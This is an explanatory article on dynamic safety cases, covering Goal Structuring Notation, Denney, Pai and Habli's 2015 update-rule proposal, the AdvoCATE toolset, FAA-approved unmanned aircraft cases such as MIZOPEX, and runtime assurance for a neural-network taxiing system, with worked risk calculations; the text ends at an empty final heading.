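# Dynamic safety cases: Denney and Pai's through-life assurance for learning systems

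## Safety cases and the 2015 proposal to update them in operation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or military authority reads it before allowing an oil platform, a railway signalling system or an aircraft into service. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, engineers wrote safety cases almost entirely as narrative text until researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which uses diagrams to link safety claims to the strategies, assumptions and evidence that support them.

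Three nodes are enough to show how it works. Suppose a farming cooperative flies a small unmanned aircraft to survey crops:

- Goal G1: a collision with another aircraft is acceptably unlikely on survey flights.
- Assumption A1, which qualifies G1: fewer than five other aircraft an hour cross the survey area.
- Solution Sn1, which supports G1: results of simulated encounters at traffic levels up to five aircraft an hour.

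In GSN, a "goal" is a claim and a "solution" is an item of evidence. In a full case, G1 would come under a broader goal, that the aircraft is acceptably safe to fly the survey, along with other goals about engine failure or a lost radio link. The diagram makes it easy to see that the simulation results count as evidence only while A1 holds, which can be hard to spot in a long report.

Safety cases go back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases* (2020). The 1988 explosion and collapse of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 workers, did much to spread them. The Cullen Inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations in 1990, and the British Ministry of Defence adopted them in 2004, according to the chronology in Denney's *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (AdvoCATE is his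 group's software for building such cases). In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk on the 2015 paper, Habli mentions reasons from other industries, such as rail privatisation, incidents and recalls that concerned the US Food and Drug Administration, and the growing complexity of cars. All of these industries had reason to doubt rules that prescribe only a process. A firm can comply with an industrial standard without ever demonstrating that its product has the properties that matter, as Diemert points out in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026). A safety case requires the firm to state those properties and argue that its product has them.

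### How a safety case goes stale

The argument in a safety case describes the system and its surroundings as they were when the regulator approved it. Habli, using a list that Rae drew up in 2009, says such an argument typically depends on a design, a configuration and environment, a list of hazards, a claim that the list is sufficient, an estimate of the risk from each hazard, claims that the chosen safeguards work, and a claim that the rejected ones were not reasonably practicable. Any of these can change, and often does. For the survey aircraft, a flying school opening nearby may be enough to invalidate A1. The simulation results would then no longer support the goal, even though they would still be accurate.

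Revising a safety case by hand is slow. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect": requirements, argument, evidence and design information all depend on one another, so a single change may force many others, which engineers have trouble finding in poorly structured documents. Diemert writes that safety cases were largely "one-off" artefacts, which firms prepared at the end of a project and did not necessarily maintain after deployment. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney acknowledged that people think "you get it approved and then forget about it," though he called the criticism unfair.

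The traditional view also gives a principled reason for leaving an approved argument alone. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes this view as holding that an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. The view has some merit, since a case that needs constant repair was probably a poor basis for approval. But it fits the survey aircraft badly, because the argument for G1 was conditional on light traffic and was sound while that condition held. The fault would lie in approving a conditional argument without assigning anyone to monitor the condition.

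In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft crashed in Afghanistan with fourteen people on board. The inquiry made a harsher criticism, warning of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety." Habli uses the phrase for the gap between a system's safety as reported and its safety as people actually run it. To illustrate this, he shows pages from the quick reference handbook of a Boeing 757, then the same pages with notes that pilots had written on them.

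Nimrod, however, is a weak example of a case where live data would remedy paper safety. Diemert reports the common view that confirmation bias played a part in the crash, meaning that people accepted claims and evidence that agreed with what they already believed about the aircraft. That is a different failure from a sound argument going out of date. Operational data can expose an assumption that no longer holds, but they give less protection when the people who write a safety case never looked for problems, because the same people would choose what to measure.

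### The proposal of Denney, Pai and Habli

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed connecting the safety argument to the running system. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai worked at NASA's Ames Research Center for the contractor SGT, and Ibrahim Habli worked at the University of York. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits them with coining the notion of dynamic safety cases. Habli and colleagues recall that Bishop and Bloomfield had already written in 2000 that work on the safety case should continue throughout the system's lifetime. The 2015 paper added a mechanism for doing this, which consists of named quantities to monitor and rules that tie their values to changes in the argument.

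In a dynamic safety case, engineers use data gathered in operation to re-examine and update the argument, the evidence and the stated confidence. The aim is to compute continuously how much confidence the current data justify in the safety of ongoing operations, and to revise the reasoning about that safety before an accident forces the revision.

Habli gives the idea four attributes. Continuity means that safety is a matter of operation, so assessment cannot end at approval. Proactivity means attending to precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as to outright faults and failures. Computability means that engineers can assess current confidence from operational data. Habli leaves open whether this requires a high degree of automation and formality, whereas Herd and Heinemann, in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), list greater formality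 among the 2015 proposal's principles. Updatability means that the argument is never complete, because the system keeps evolving, but stays well formed, with its gaps marked as open tasks.

The work cycles through four stages: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. It uses maintenance records, operational data, incident reports and safety management data. Habli places the cycle within a larger frame of development, operations, regulation and organisational culture, since these all affect whether anyone acts on the results.

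The Identify stage starts from the safety case. Engineers look for its assurance deficits, which are the known sources of uncertainty in it, and map each one to one or more assurance variables. An assurance variable is a measurable property of the system or its environment that represents the deficit. For the survey aircraft, the deficit is uncertainty about how busy the airspace will become, and the variable is the number of other aircraft that cross it in an hour. Engineers have to repeat this stage whenever the system or its surroundings change, because the safety argument then changes and has different deficits.

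The monitor stage takes those variables as input and produces data. Habli relates the variables to leading and lagging indicators, a standard distinction in safety work. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure that has already occurred, such as collisions. A leading indicator, such as the number of times another aircraft passes uncomfortably close, gives warning while there is still time to act. Traffic density is another leading indicator, and a fairly early one.

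The Analyse step compares the data with a threshold for each deficit and produces a revised degree of confidence in the claims that the deficit affects. Because claims in an argument support one another, a loss of confidence low in the diagram must also lower confidence in the claims above it. Less trust in the traffic assumption means less trust in G1, which in turn means less trust that the aircraft is safe to fly. Habli suggests Bayesian reasoning for this step, again with a question mark beside it.

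The Respond stage uses the result to change the system, its environment or the safety case itself. The rules for this stage depend on how far the new data shift confidence, which responses people have planned in advance, how much automation is available, and how urgent the matter is. The cooperative might ground its aircraft, fly at quieter hours, or commission new simulations at a higher traffic level.

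### The formal elements and two update rules

Software can carry out parts of this cycle only if the safety case is something more definite than a document. The proposal therefore names five elements. The argument is an explicit structure, and its nodes carry metadata, that is, attached information that a program can search. A confidence structure records how sure the engineers are of each claim and how that confidence passes from evidence to claim; in 2011 and 2012 the same three researchers had modelled it with Bayesian networks, graphs in which the probability of each statement depends on the statements linked to it. The remaining elements are the assurance variables, the monitors and the update rules. Habli gives a monitor this type:

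`(AVar* → EnumVal | ContinuousVal) × Period`

A monitor is a function paired with a period of time. The function takes one or more assurance variables and returns either a value from a fixed list, such as "low" or "high", or a number on a continuous scale. A traffic monitor for the survey area might return the number of aircraft and have a period of one hour.

An update rule consists of a condition and an action, with an arrow between them. One of the two published examples concerns air traffic:

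`not(trafficDensity < n) ⇒ forEach(y :: solves* Contextualizes | replaceWith(y, empty))`

The condition becomes true when traffic density is no longer below the limit n. The action then applies to every node y that matches the description after the double colon. "Contextualizes" links an assumption to the node it qualifies, and "solves" links a supporting node to the node it supports. The star means "zero or more times". So y covers the node that the traffic assumption qualifies and everything beneath that node in the argument, and the rule replaces each of them with nothing. Habli describes the rule as removing a branch that depends on an invalidated assumption.

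If n is five and the monitor reports six aircraft in an hour, A1 fails. A1 qualifies G1, and Sn1 supports G1, so G1 and Sn1 both disappear from the diagram. The broader goal, that the aircraft is acceptably safe to fly the survey, remains, and anyone who opens the case can see that it has no support about collisions.

The rule is better suited to a sketch than to a working tool. Simulations at five aircraft an hour still provide some evidence about conditions at six, but the rule removes the entire branch and does not restore it when traffic falls again. The formula also does not name the assumption, so a reader has to infer it from the variable in the condition.

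The other example leaves the argument intact and gives a person something to do:

`confidence(NodeX) < n ⇒ forEach(E :: dependsOn(E); traceTo(NodeX) | createTask(engineer, inspect(E), urgent))`

When confidence in a node X falls below the threshold n, the rule creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect each item of evidence E that X depends on and that traces to X. For example, suppose G1 has a threshold of 0.9 and rests on the simulations, a radar survey and a set of pilot reports. If a run of close passes lowers confidence in G1 from 0.95 to 0.88, the engineer receives three urgent tasks. The rule does not rank them, so in a safety case with hundreds of items of evidence, a drop in confidence near the top of the argument could overwhelm the engineer with equally urgent tasks.

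The respond stage allows changes to the system, but neither rule changes the aircraft. The published examples alter only the argument or someone's task list, so people must decide whether the survey flights continue in the meantime, using procedures that the rules do not contain.

### What four pages left undone

The 2015 paper, published in the new-ideas track of a software engineering conference, is a research vision. It used an aviation example to motivate the approach and identified what a formal framework would need, but it did not test whether a dynamic safety case makes any operation safer. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, still found practical applications scarce.

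The 2015 proposal also left open which deficits to monitor. A large safety case contains more sources of uncertainty than anyone can measure, and Habli lists how to choose the most important ones as an open question. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy later offered a systematic method in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. Analysts go through the argument claim by claim, ask what could happen in operation to challenge each one, and specify the evidence that would reveal it. This is better than measuring whatever the system happens to record, and it makes analysts look for reasons to doubt their own case, but it still depends on them thinking of each challenge.

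Combining confidence has proved harder. Herd and Heinemann developed one method for a driving function that detects traffic cones at roadworks. They give each claim a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to one. With r observations in favour and s against, belief is r/(r+s+2), disbelief is s/(r+s+2) and uncertainty is 2/(r+s+2). Their detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956 in the claim about its performance. They then add some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data. During operation, a monitor takes ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

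Adding the new counts to the old ones would barely lower the expected value, from 0.9562 to 0.9560 after nine good frames and one violation. Herd and Heinemann therefore deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating by adding a step that moves belief directly to disbelief when a violation occurs. In their simulated drives, belief in the claim fell at once after violations and recovered slowly. This is sensible for a warning system, but it makes the result harder to interpret as an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, because the size of the drop reflects a choice about caution as well as the evidence.

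The demonstration also relied on the simulator's record of where every cone stood to count the ones the detector missed, and a car on a motorway has no such record. The method further assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is implausible for continuous video, and Herd and Heinemann leave that correlation to future work. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai instead use data from operation to revise numerical estimates of risk.

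Diemert also asks how to choose n in any rule of the form "confidence below n", and whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 means anything when both figures come from expert judgement. A confidence of 0.96 in a safety claim measures how strongly an expert believes the claim, but readers tend to mistake such numbers for failure rates, in this case four failures in a hundred. Diemert found no existing method that computes overall confidence for a case whose argument, evidence and indicators all change, and he built his own around verbal grades such as "very high belief". This suggests that in 2015 nobody yet knew how to properly calculate the confidence that the urgent-inspection rule depended on.

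Habli and colleagues raised a more basic problem than these technical gaps. They reviewed the research on ordinary safety cases and judged the evidence for their value to be poor, though they noted that most other safety methods have not been properly tested either. They also suggested that doing safety case work by hand, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may help because it makes engineers think hard about their system. If so, software that prunes branches and recomputes confidence by itself could remove part of the benefit. The inspection rule, which sends a person back to the evidence, seems more likely to preserve that benefit than the traffic rule.

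### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Every monitor in the scheme tracks a quantity that somebody thought of beforehand, and an assurance deficit is by definition a known source of uncertainty, so a hazard that nobody thought of has no monitor. Habli raises this objection himself as the problem of "unknown unknowns". He answers that, according to almost all theories of safety, accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse, or low on people's list of priorities.

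This is well supported as a statement about past accidents. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Habli and colleagues cite as a critic of safety cases, also starts from the observation that major accidents have warning signs, and in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015) she looks for ways to catch them. But the signs are much easier to see after an accident. An investigator can trace a crash back to the one worn part that caused it, but before the crash an engineer would have seen that part among all the worn parts in the fleet, nearly all of which will never hurt anyone.

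A dynamic safety case might also miss the signs. Suppose someone near the farmland starts jamming satellite navigation, a hazard that the survey aircraft's safety case doesn't cover. The traffic monitor would still correctly report three aircraft an hour and G1 would keep its support, but the operator would learn nothing about the danger from those figures. Under an update rule like Herd and Heinemann's, each quiet period would even raise belief in the monitored claim.

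The cycle also takes in incident reports and maintenance records, which offer a better defence because, unlike monitors, they are not limited to variables chosen in advance. If an operator reports that the aircraft drifted off its track for a minute, an engineer can ask why, add a deficit to the safety case and choose a variable for it. This answers the objection for hazards that give some warning, but only if someone reads the report and takes it seriously. Habli himself lists low priority among the reasons information is missed, and neither of the published update rules addresses that problem.

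His appeal to the history of accidents is also weakest for new kinds of system. The theories he relies on came from industries with long records of operation and failure, but a system that behaves in new ways has few past incidents from which to learn what a warning looks like. Yet the same talk presents dynamic safety cases as particularly important now because growing autonomy and adaptation make safe operation more uncertain, even in aviation and car-making.

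## The AdvoCATE toolset and its use for unmanned aircraft

The update rules of 2015 require a safety case that a program can search and edit. Denney and Pai were already building software for this in 2012, when they and Pohl introduced the Assurance Case Automation Toolset in *AdvoCATE*. The toolset began as an editor for GSN diagrams that could attach metadata to each node and exchange files with three other safety case editors. Later versions added the engineering records that an argument draws on. Denney lists a hazard log, a requirements log, an evidence log, a safety architecture (a model of how accidents develop and what could stop them) and the argument itself. NASA's *AdvoCATE User Guide* (2022) also covers descriptions of a system's components and functions, including how each can go wrong.

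One hazard in Denney and Pai's (2017) talk *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, an encounter with a light aircraft, shows how the parts connect. The hazard log lists two possible effects, a near miss and a midair collision, and rates both as "probable" before any safeguards. It then lists controls, including detect-and-avoid equipment and a way to terminate the flight, and lowers the likelihood to "extremely remote". Oddly, it also lowers the severity of the collision from catastrophic to hazardous, even though radar only makes a collision less likely.

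Each control reappears as a barrier in the safety architecture and leads to requirements, such as how well a ground radar must detect intruders. The argument includes a goal stating that the team has acceptably mitigated the encounter. A lower-level claim, that ground-based surveillance can detect and track intruders, rests on claims about the radar, its blind cone directly overhead and the operator's display. The evidence includes display calibration and pre-flight checks. An engineer who learns that the calibration was faulty can follow the links up to the surveillance claim, then to the barrier, and then to the hazard whose risk rating depended on that barrier working.

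### Generating and reading an argument

Safety arguments for real aircraft are large. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* mentions one slice of an unmanned aircraft's safety case with more than 500 elements. With most tools at the time, engineers had to build arguments this large by copying and pasting. AdvoCATE instead uses argument patterns, which are arguments with blanks that each have a type, such as "hazard" or "requirement". Marks on the links show which branches are optional, which are alternatives and which repeat.

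Suppose the survey aircraft's hazard table has three rows, each with one hazard and two controls. The program puts the first hazard into the goal "{hazard} is acceptably mitigated", adds the pattern's strategy node, and creates a goal for each of the two controls. It repeats this for the other rows and ends with three hazard goals and six control goals. If the cooperative later adds a fourth hazard to the table, engineers can regenerate the argument to include the new branch. This saves labour, but it also repeats any weak step in the pattern's reasoning in every branch.

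The same mechanism can turn a computer proof into part of a safety case. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai demonstrate this on the autopilot of NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft. They start from the claim that the code correctly computes the setting of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, during descent. A first pattern pairs this English claim with a version in the input language of AutoCert, a program that analyses source code. AutoCert works out what must hold at each point in the code and produces verification conditions, logical statements that together imply the claim. Automated theorem provers then try to prove each one. The results go into a data table, which AdvoCATE uses to fill a second pattern. It then attaches the resulting branch to the safety case below the formal claim.

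A reviewer can open the branch and see which proof supports which condition, and under what assumptions, whereas a conventional safety case would just cite AutoCert's result. If AutoCert cannot break a requirement down further, the pattern requires human inspection. People also have to judge whether the formal claim means the same as the English one, and whether the axioms behind the proofs are true of the aircraft.

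To keep a big argument readable, an engineer can fold a whole branch, such as a long proof, into a single node. The folded node still counts as undeveloped if anything inside it lacks support, so folding cannot hide unfinished work. Modules divide the argument among teams, and one module can cite a claim that another supports. Engineers can also search the argument with a query language. Denney and Pai's *Automated Assurance Cases* gives an example query for the parts of an argument that address two federal airworthiness rules. The software draws those parts and collapses the rest. The query will miss a relevant claim if nobody tagged or worded it in those terms.

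### What the software can check

AdvoCATE can verify an argument's structure by checking that it starts from a goal and contains no loops. Users can also check whether every path ends in evidence. Under the strict rules, one goal may not directly support another, so the survey aircraft's broad safety goal could not link straight to G1. It would need a strategy node in between, such as "argue over each hazard", to explain why the smaller goals together support the larger one. The tool also permits a looser convention in which one goal can directly support another.

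AdvoCATE also computes metrics. In the 2012 version, coverage is the number of claims that end in evidence divided by the total number of claims, so an argument that supports 40 of its 50 claims scores 0.8. But a claim about radar range that rests on a battery test would pass the structural checks and raise the score. Denney and Pai classify the search for fallacies, gaps in knowledge and counter-evidence separately, as argument validation, which needs people who understand the aircraft. In 2020 Denney told NASA that he and Pai had no personal experience as evaluators of safety cases and needed insight from those who make the decisions. The tool offers least help with a regulator's main difficulty, which is judging whether the claims are true.

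### Bow ties and the safety architecture

AdvoCATE uses bow tie diagrams to show how an accident could unfold, because a GSN argument gives reasons to believe that a safeguard works but shows the sequence of events poorly. Aviation regulators already knew these diagrams. Clothier, Denney and Pai (2022), in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, define the hazard in such a diagram as a normal activity that could cause harm if people lose control of it, such as flying beyond the pilot's sight. The diagram runs from left to right. A threat, such as another aircraft entering the area, can cause the top event, which is the loss of control, here a loss of safe separation. The top event can lead to a consequence, here a midair collision. Prevention barriers are to the left of the top event and recovery barriers to the right. A barrier consists of one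 or more controls, and an escalation factor is anything that weakens a control, such as bad weather.

Each bow tie has one hazard and one top event, so a single operation needs many of them, and they overlap. Denney, Pai and Whiteside's *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* uses the example of flight trials in which an intruding aircraft is a threat in one diagram and the top event in another, where it has causes of its own. Engineers who drew the two diagrams separately could change a barrier in one and forget to change it in the other. AdvoCATE therefore stores a safety architecture, a connected network of events and barriers for each hazard, and draws every bow tie as a view of it. The software warns when no barrier stands between two events or when the same control appears twice on one path. For example, after the engineers split "loss of safe separation" into an earlier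 and a later stage, it warned that there was no barrier between the two.

The safety architecture also supports a calculation of risk. Engineers estimate how often each threat occurs and give each barrier an integrity, the probability that it does its job when called upon. The following figures for the survey aircraft are invented, purely as an illustration:

- Another aircraft enters the survey area on 2% of flights, and surveillance with an integrity of 0.95 stands in the way.
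- The survey aircraft strays outside its area on 0.5% of flights, and a flight-abort system with an integrity of 0.90 stands in the way.
- If separation is lost, an emergency descent with an integrity of 0.80 prevents a collision.

The probability that a path runs its course is the probability of the threat multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails:

`Intrusion to loss of separation: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001`

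`Straying to loss of separation: 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005`

`Either: 0.001 + 0.0005 − (0.001 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015`

`Collision: 0.0015 × 0.20 = 0.0003`

The subtraction in the third line applies the inclusion-exclusion principle to avoid double-counting flights on which both events happen. The result is three collisions in 10,000 flights, compared with about 249 without barriers. Engineers combine this probability with the severity of a collision in a risk matrix to determine the residual risk.

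Denney cautiously assumes that a threat with no barrier in front of it always causes the top event, and the example makes the same assumption about collisions. This may overstate the risk, but assuming that barriers fail independently can understate it. If surveillance and the emergency descent both depend on one radar, and surveillance fails only when the radar is down, then the descent fails whenever surveillance does. The intrusion path alone then yields 0.001 collisions per flight, and the total rises to about 0.0011, nearly four times the first answer. The warning about repeated controls would catch this only if somebody had entered the radar as the same control in both places. Clothier and colleagues call bow-tie risk assessment inherently qualitative and caution that a simple numerical model reduces accuracy. The numbers seem more useful for comparing sets of barriers than for predicting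 how many aircraft will collide.

### MIZOPEX

The Marginal Ice Zones Observations and Processes Experiment (MIZOPEX) was a NASA Earth-science mission that studied the ocean, ice and atmosphere north of Alaska in 2013. It used two small unmanned aircraft types, NASA's SIERRA and the University of Alaska Fairbanks' ScanEagle, which flew from Oliktok Point. To reach international airspace, they had to cross 16 nautical miles of US airspace in a corridor one mile wide. Pilots in US airspace must see and avoid other aircraft, and unmanned flights normally relied on observers on the ground or in a chase plane to do this. The Arctic was too dangerous for observers, so the mission proposed using an air-defence radar instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, required a safety case before approving any substitute for observers.

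Denney, Pai and colleagues write in *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations* that the case had to show that the radar would detect an approaching aircraft early enough for the unmanned one to avoid it, and that the team had dealt with the new hazards of relying on a radar.

The argument about detection depended on whether the radar could detect an intruder early enough for the unmanned aircraft to leave the corridor. From the middle of the corridor, an unmanned aircraft flying into a headwind would need up to 441 seconds to turn round and leave. An intruder at 250 knots, the assumed worst case, covers 30.65 nautical miles in that time, and the team added one more mile for safety. The manufacturer gave the radar's range as 40.5 nautical miles, but flight tests with a piloted light aircraft found only 33. Around the southern end, where the radar stood, this cut the spare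 distance from 8.85 to 1.35 nautical miles, or about 19 seconds of flight at 250 knots. The operator would have had very little time to decide whether an aircraft was a danger, so the team let its aircraft enter the corridor only when the surrounding airspace was clear and likely to remain so. This change of procedure in response to new data resembled what the 2015 cycle would later recommend, though people made it by hand and before the mission flew.

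The team identified five classes of hazard in the radar arrangement, including loss of the radar and a fast aircraft arriving from the north, where coverage was incomplete. Across the phases of flight, these produced 26 scenarios that could end in a midair collision. Local traffic data were mostly unavailable, so the team rated likelihood in words. Most of the safeguards were procedures. For example, observers at the airfield checked the radar's blind cone before take-off, and an unmanned aircraft that lost its control link would circle at a set point. Loss of the radar kept a residual rating of "High / Medium", which seems to conflict with the team's rule that high risk was unacceptable. If the radar failed while the unmanned aircraft was on its way home, the plan was to keep flying and ask air traffic control to track it and alert others.

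The FAA approved the case and authorised the flights. To the knowledge of Denney and colleagues, this was the first approval of a civil unmanned operation in US airspace that used ground-based radar to detect and avoid other aircraft. AdvoCATE seems to have played a small part. The team submitted a report in the FAA's preferred format, and Denney and Pai note that the FAA did not require an explicit argument and that they were still preparing one after the approval. The published GSN diagram rearranges the material of the approved case to show what an argument would look like.

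### Later approvals, demonstrations and flight data

AdvoCATE had a clearer role in NASA's trials of a traffic management system for small drones at Crows Landing in California. Several aircraft flew there at once, some beyond their pilots' sight, over sparsely populated land and in airspace that other aircraft could enter. The FAA wanted to see how the barriers worked together and how far they reduced risk, and it sometimes wanted details of a single barrier, such as the radar. The team used AdvoCATE's bow ties and simplified views to provide both, and structured arguments to support the surveillance and avoidance functions. The FAA examined and accepted the safety case and approved the flights. Denney and colleagues, who developed AdvoCATE, judge that the views and the risk analysis were instrumental in that decision.

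The Swift work shows that AdvoCATE can merge hand-written and generated arguments for a real autopilot, but the published accounts present it as an illustration of the method and report no regulatory approval based on it. Denney also lists cases for Wainwright in Alaska and Reno-Stead Airport in Nevada, but he marks one as outsourced and the other as transferred to Reno, so MIZOPEX and Crows Landing are the only two on his list with FAA approval.

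None of the published accounts reports that anyone revised one of these safety cases using data from the approved flights. MIZOPEX came closest, because the FAA required the team to track hazards and monitor operations, and the safety plan included collecting traffic data during the mission to test assumptions, find new hazards and update the case. The 2014 paper on the mission, published after the flights had ended, describes this plan but reports no resulting revision. In 2017 Denney and Pai still described their focus as assurance before a system enters service, with in-service monitoring as a future direction. In the 2020 NASA article, they still hoped to give AdvoCATE "some means for updating operational information" during a mission.

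## Updating the safety case of an aircraft steered by a neural network

Denney and Pai worked out how such updating could work for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A camera on the wing films the runway ahead. A neural network of about 100 layers uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway's. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. The hazard is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

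The network is a learning-enabled component, so its behaviour comes from training on images and can go wrong in scenes unlike them. In their 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues listed shadows, an obscured centreline, a runway intersection without a centreline and the network veering off the line as anomalies. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated a similar experimental learning-based taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames, as part of a project with the European aviation regulator.

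The NASA team updates its assurance on two timescales. During a taxi run, software forecasts whether the aircraft is about to stray too far and can stop it. Between runs, engineers revise the risk assessment in the safety case. The reason for this split, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), is that a structured argument exists mainly to convince people, so it makes sense to revise it at set points between missions, whereas the aircraft needs a number it can act on immediately.

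### The forecast during a run

The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the runway centreline, a limit that professional pilots helped to set. The neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but it gives a single figure even when it is badly wrong. Asaadi and colleagues therefore added a second model, a dynamic Bayesian network, which tracks how probabilities change from one moment to the next. It divides the width of the runway into nine strips and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It uses the camera image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, and a detector for unfamiliar images. When the detector flags an image, the model relies less on that image.

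The model then looks ahead in six steps of a third of a second. The team chose these two seconds because the aircraft would take about that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The claim that the aircraft is within the limit fails under this condition:

`Pr(|true distance from centreline| ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3`

The software turns the result into a command to stop, slow down or continue. The 30% threshold is based on the engineering judgement of the team's industrial partners, who had to weigh the risk of an overrun against stopping too often.

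The team tested the Bayesian model in a flight simulator, which records the aircraft's true position. Under an overcast sky at 12:15, the neural network's estimates revealed only 1% of the violations of the limit. The model detected 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the neural network detected 20% of violations and the model 80%. A neural network with different training detected between 85% and 95% of violations in three other conditions, where the model made no errors.

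These results are a good reason not to use the neural network to assess its own reliability. They are weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a real runway, since the team built it from about 37,000 simulated images and tested it only at constant taxiing speed. The model also depends on the same camera as the neural network, so a camera fault could cause errors in both unless the detector flags it.

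### The revision between runs

The slower loop is meant to catch practical drift, the gradual rise in risk that goes unnoticed when people relax safeguards in daily use and no accident happens. Suppose a busy airport wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so its operators let the neural network keep control through larger deviations than the safety case allows. Nothing goes wrong, and the looser practice becomes normal. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping pace with speeding traffic, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

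In Denney and Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. The bow tie diagram shows two threats, a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. One of the barriers, "perception failover", disengages the neural network when the aircraft deviates too far. Emergency braking is the last barrier before an overrun.

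Denney and Pai use safety indicators to connect the diagram to operations. Each consists of a measured quantity, a threshold, and a period or number of operations over which the threshold applies. In the example, the target level of safety of one overrun per million taxi operations becomes the indicator "no more than one overrun in 1,000,000 operations". Because overruns are so rare, the barriers also have their own indicators, and barrier failures should show up much sooner.

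The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from flights. Before deployment, perception failover works in 24 of 32 tests. Denney and Pai represent its integrity with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, and use the numbers of successes and failures as its two parameters. Operators then relax the barrier, and it fails four times in ten operations. The update simply adds the new counts to the old ones:

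`Before: Beta(24, 8), mean = 24/32 = 0.75`

`After: Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), mean = 30/42 ≈ 0.714`

A failure here means a breach of the original requirement, even though operators have since changed the setting. This is sensible because otherwise anyone who relaxed a barrier would also relax the test of whether it works.

The four failures also imply that the markings were invisible at least four times, because the barrier would not have been needed otherwise. That raises the estimated probability of invisible markings from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. The risk ratio, which is the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. The risk category stays "low", which Denney and Pai take as a sign that the change may be acceptable, although the ratio shows that risk is rising. They suggest fitting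 a line through successive ratios, whose slope shows how fast the operation is drifting.

In the next step, operators also delay emergency braking, and its integrity falls to about 0.96. The probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 in 10,000 and the category becomes "medium", possibly before any overrun has occurred. Denney and Pai give the new risk ratio as about 10, but that figure compares the new probability with the one after the first relaxation. Their definition requires a comparison with the approved baseline, which gives a ratio of 15. This error matters in a method for detecting drift, because a series of small relaxations can go unnoticed if each is compared only with the previous one.

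### Checking the example

The indicator for perception failover allows two failures in ten operations, so four failures breach it even though the risk category has not changed. Such a breach could be the early warning that the method is meant to provide, or it could be chance. If the barrier still worked exactly as well as in testing and was used in every operation, it would fail at least three times in about 47% of ten-operation samples and at least four times in about 22%. An operator who treated each breach as drift would therefore spend a lot of time investigating chance variation. Samples of 50 or 100 operations would distinguish drift from chance better, but the warning would come later.

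The counting rule has a more serious problem. The example counts the six operations without a recorded failure as successful disengagements when it calculates barrier integrity, but as operations with visible markings when it calculates the probability of invisible markings. If the markings were visible, the barrier was not needed in those six operations, and it failed all four times it was needed. The updated distribution would then be Beta(24, 12), with a mean of 0.667, and the risk ratio would be about 1.7. Operators can avoid this error only by recording how often each barrier is needed as well as how often it fails.

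The example is also less informative about relaxed barriers than it seems, because most of the increase comes from the environment. The barrier's probability of failure rises by a seventh, from 0.25 to 0.286, while the probability of invisible markings rises by a third. Relaxing the barrier would by itself give a ratio of only about 1.13. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which comes from changes within the system, from changes in its environment, yet they present this as an example of practical drift. If markings were invisible in only 5% of operations, the chance of finding them invisible in four or more of ten operations would be about one in a thousand. An engineer who saw such data should probably question the 5% figure before blaming the barrier.

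Even the approved baseline, at 1.60 overruns in 100,000 operations, is 16 times the target of one in a million. Denney and Pai allow separate targets for particular conditions. If a tenth of all taxiing takes place on wet runways at dusk, they would allow one overrun in 100,000 of those operations. The baseline exceeds that target too, and the target would leave no allowance for overruns in the other nine-tenths of taxiing. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the "low" risk category meets the target.

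### Showing the results and deciding what to do

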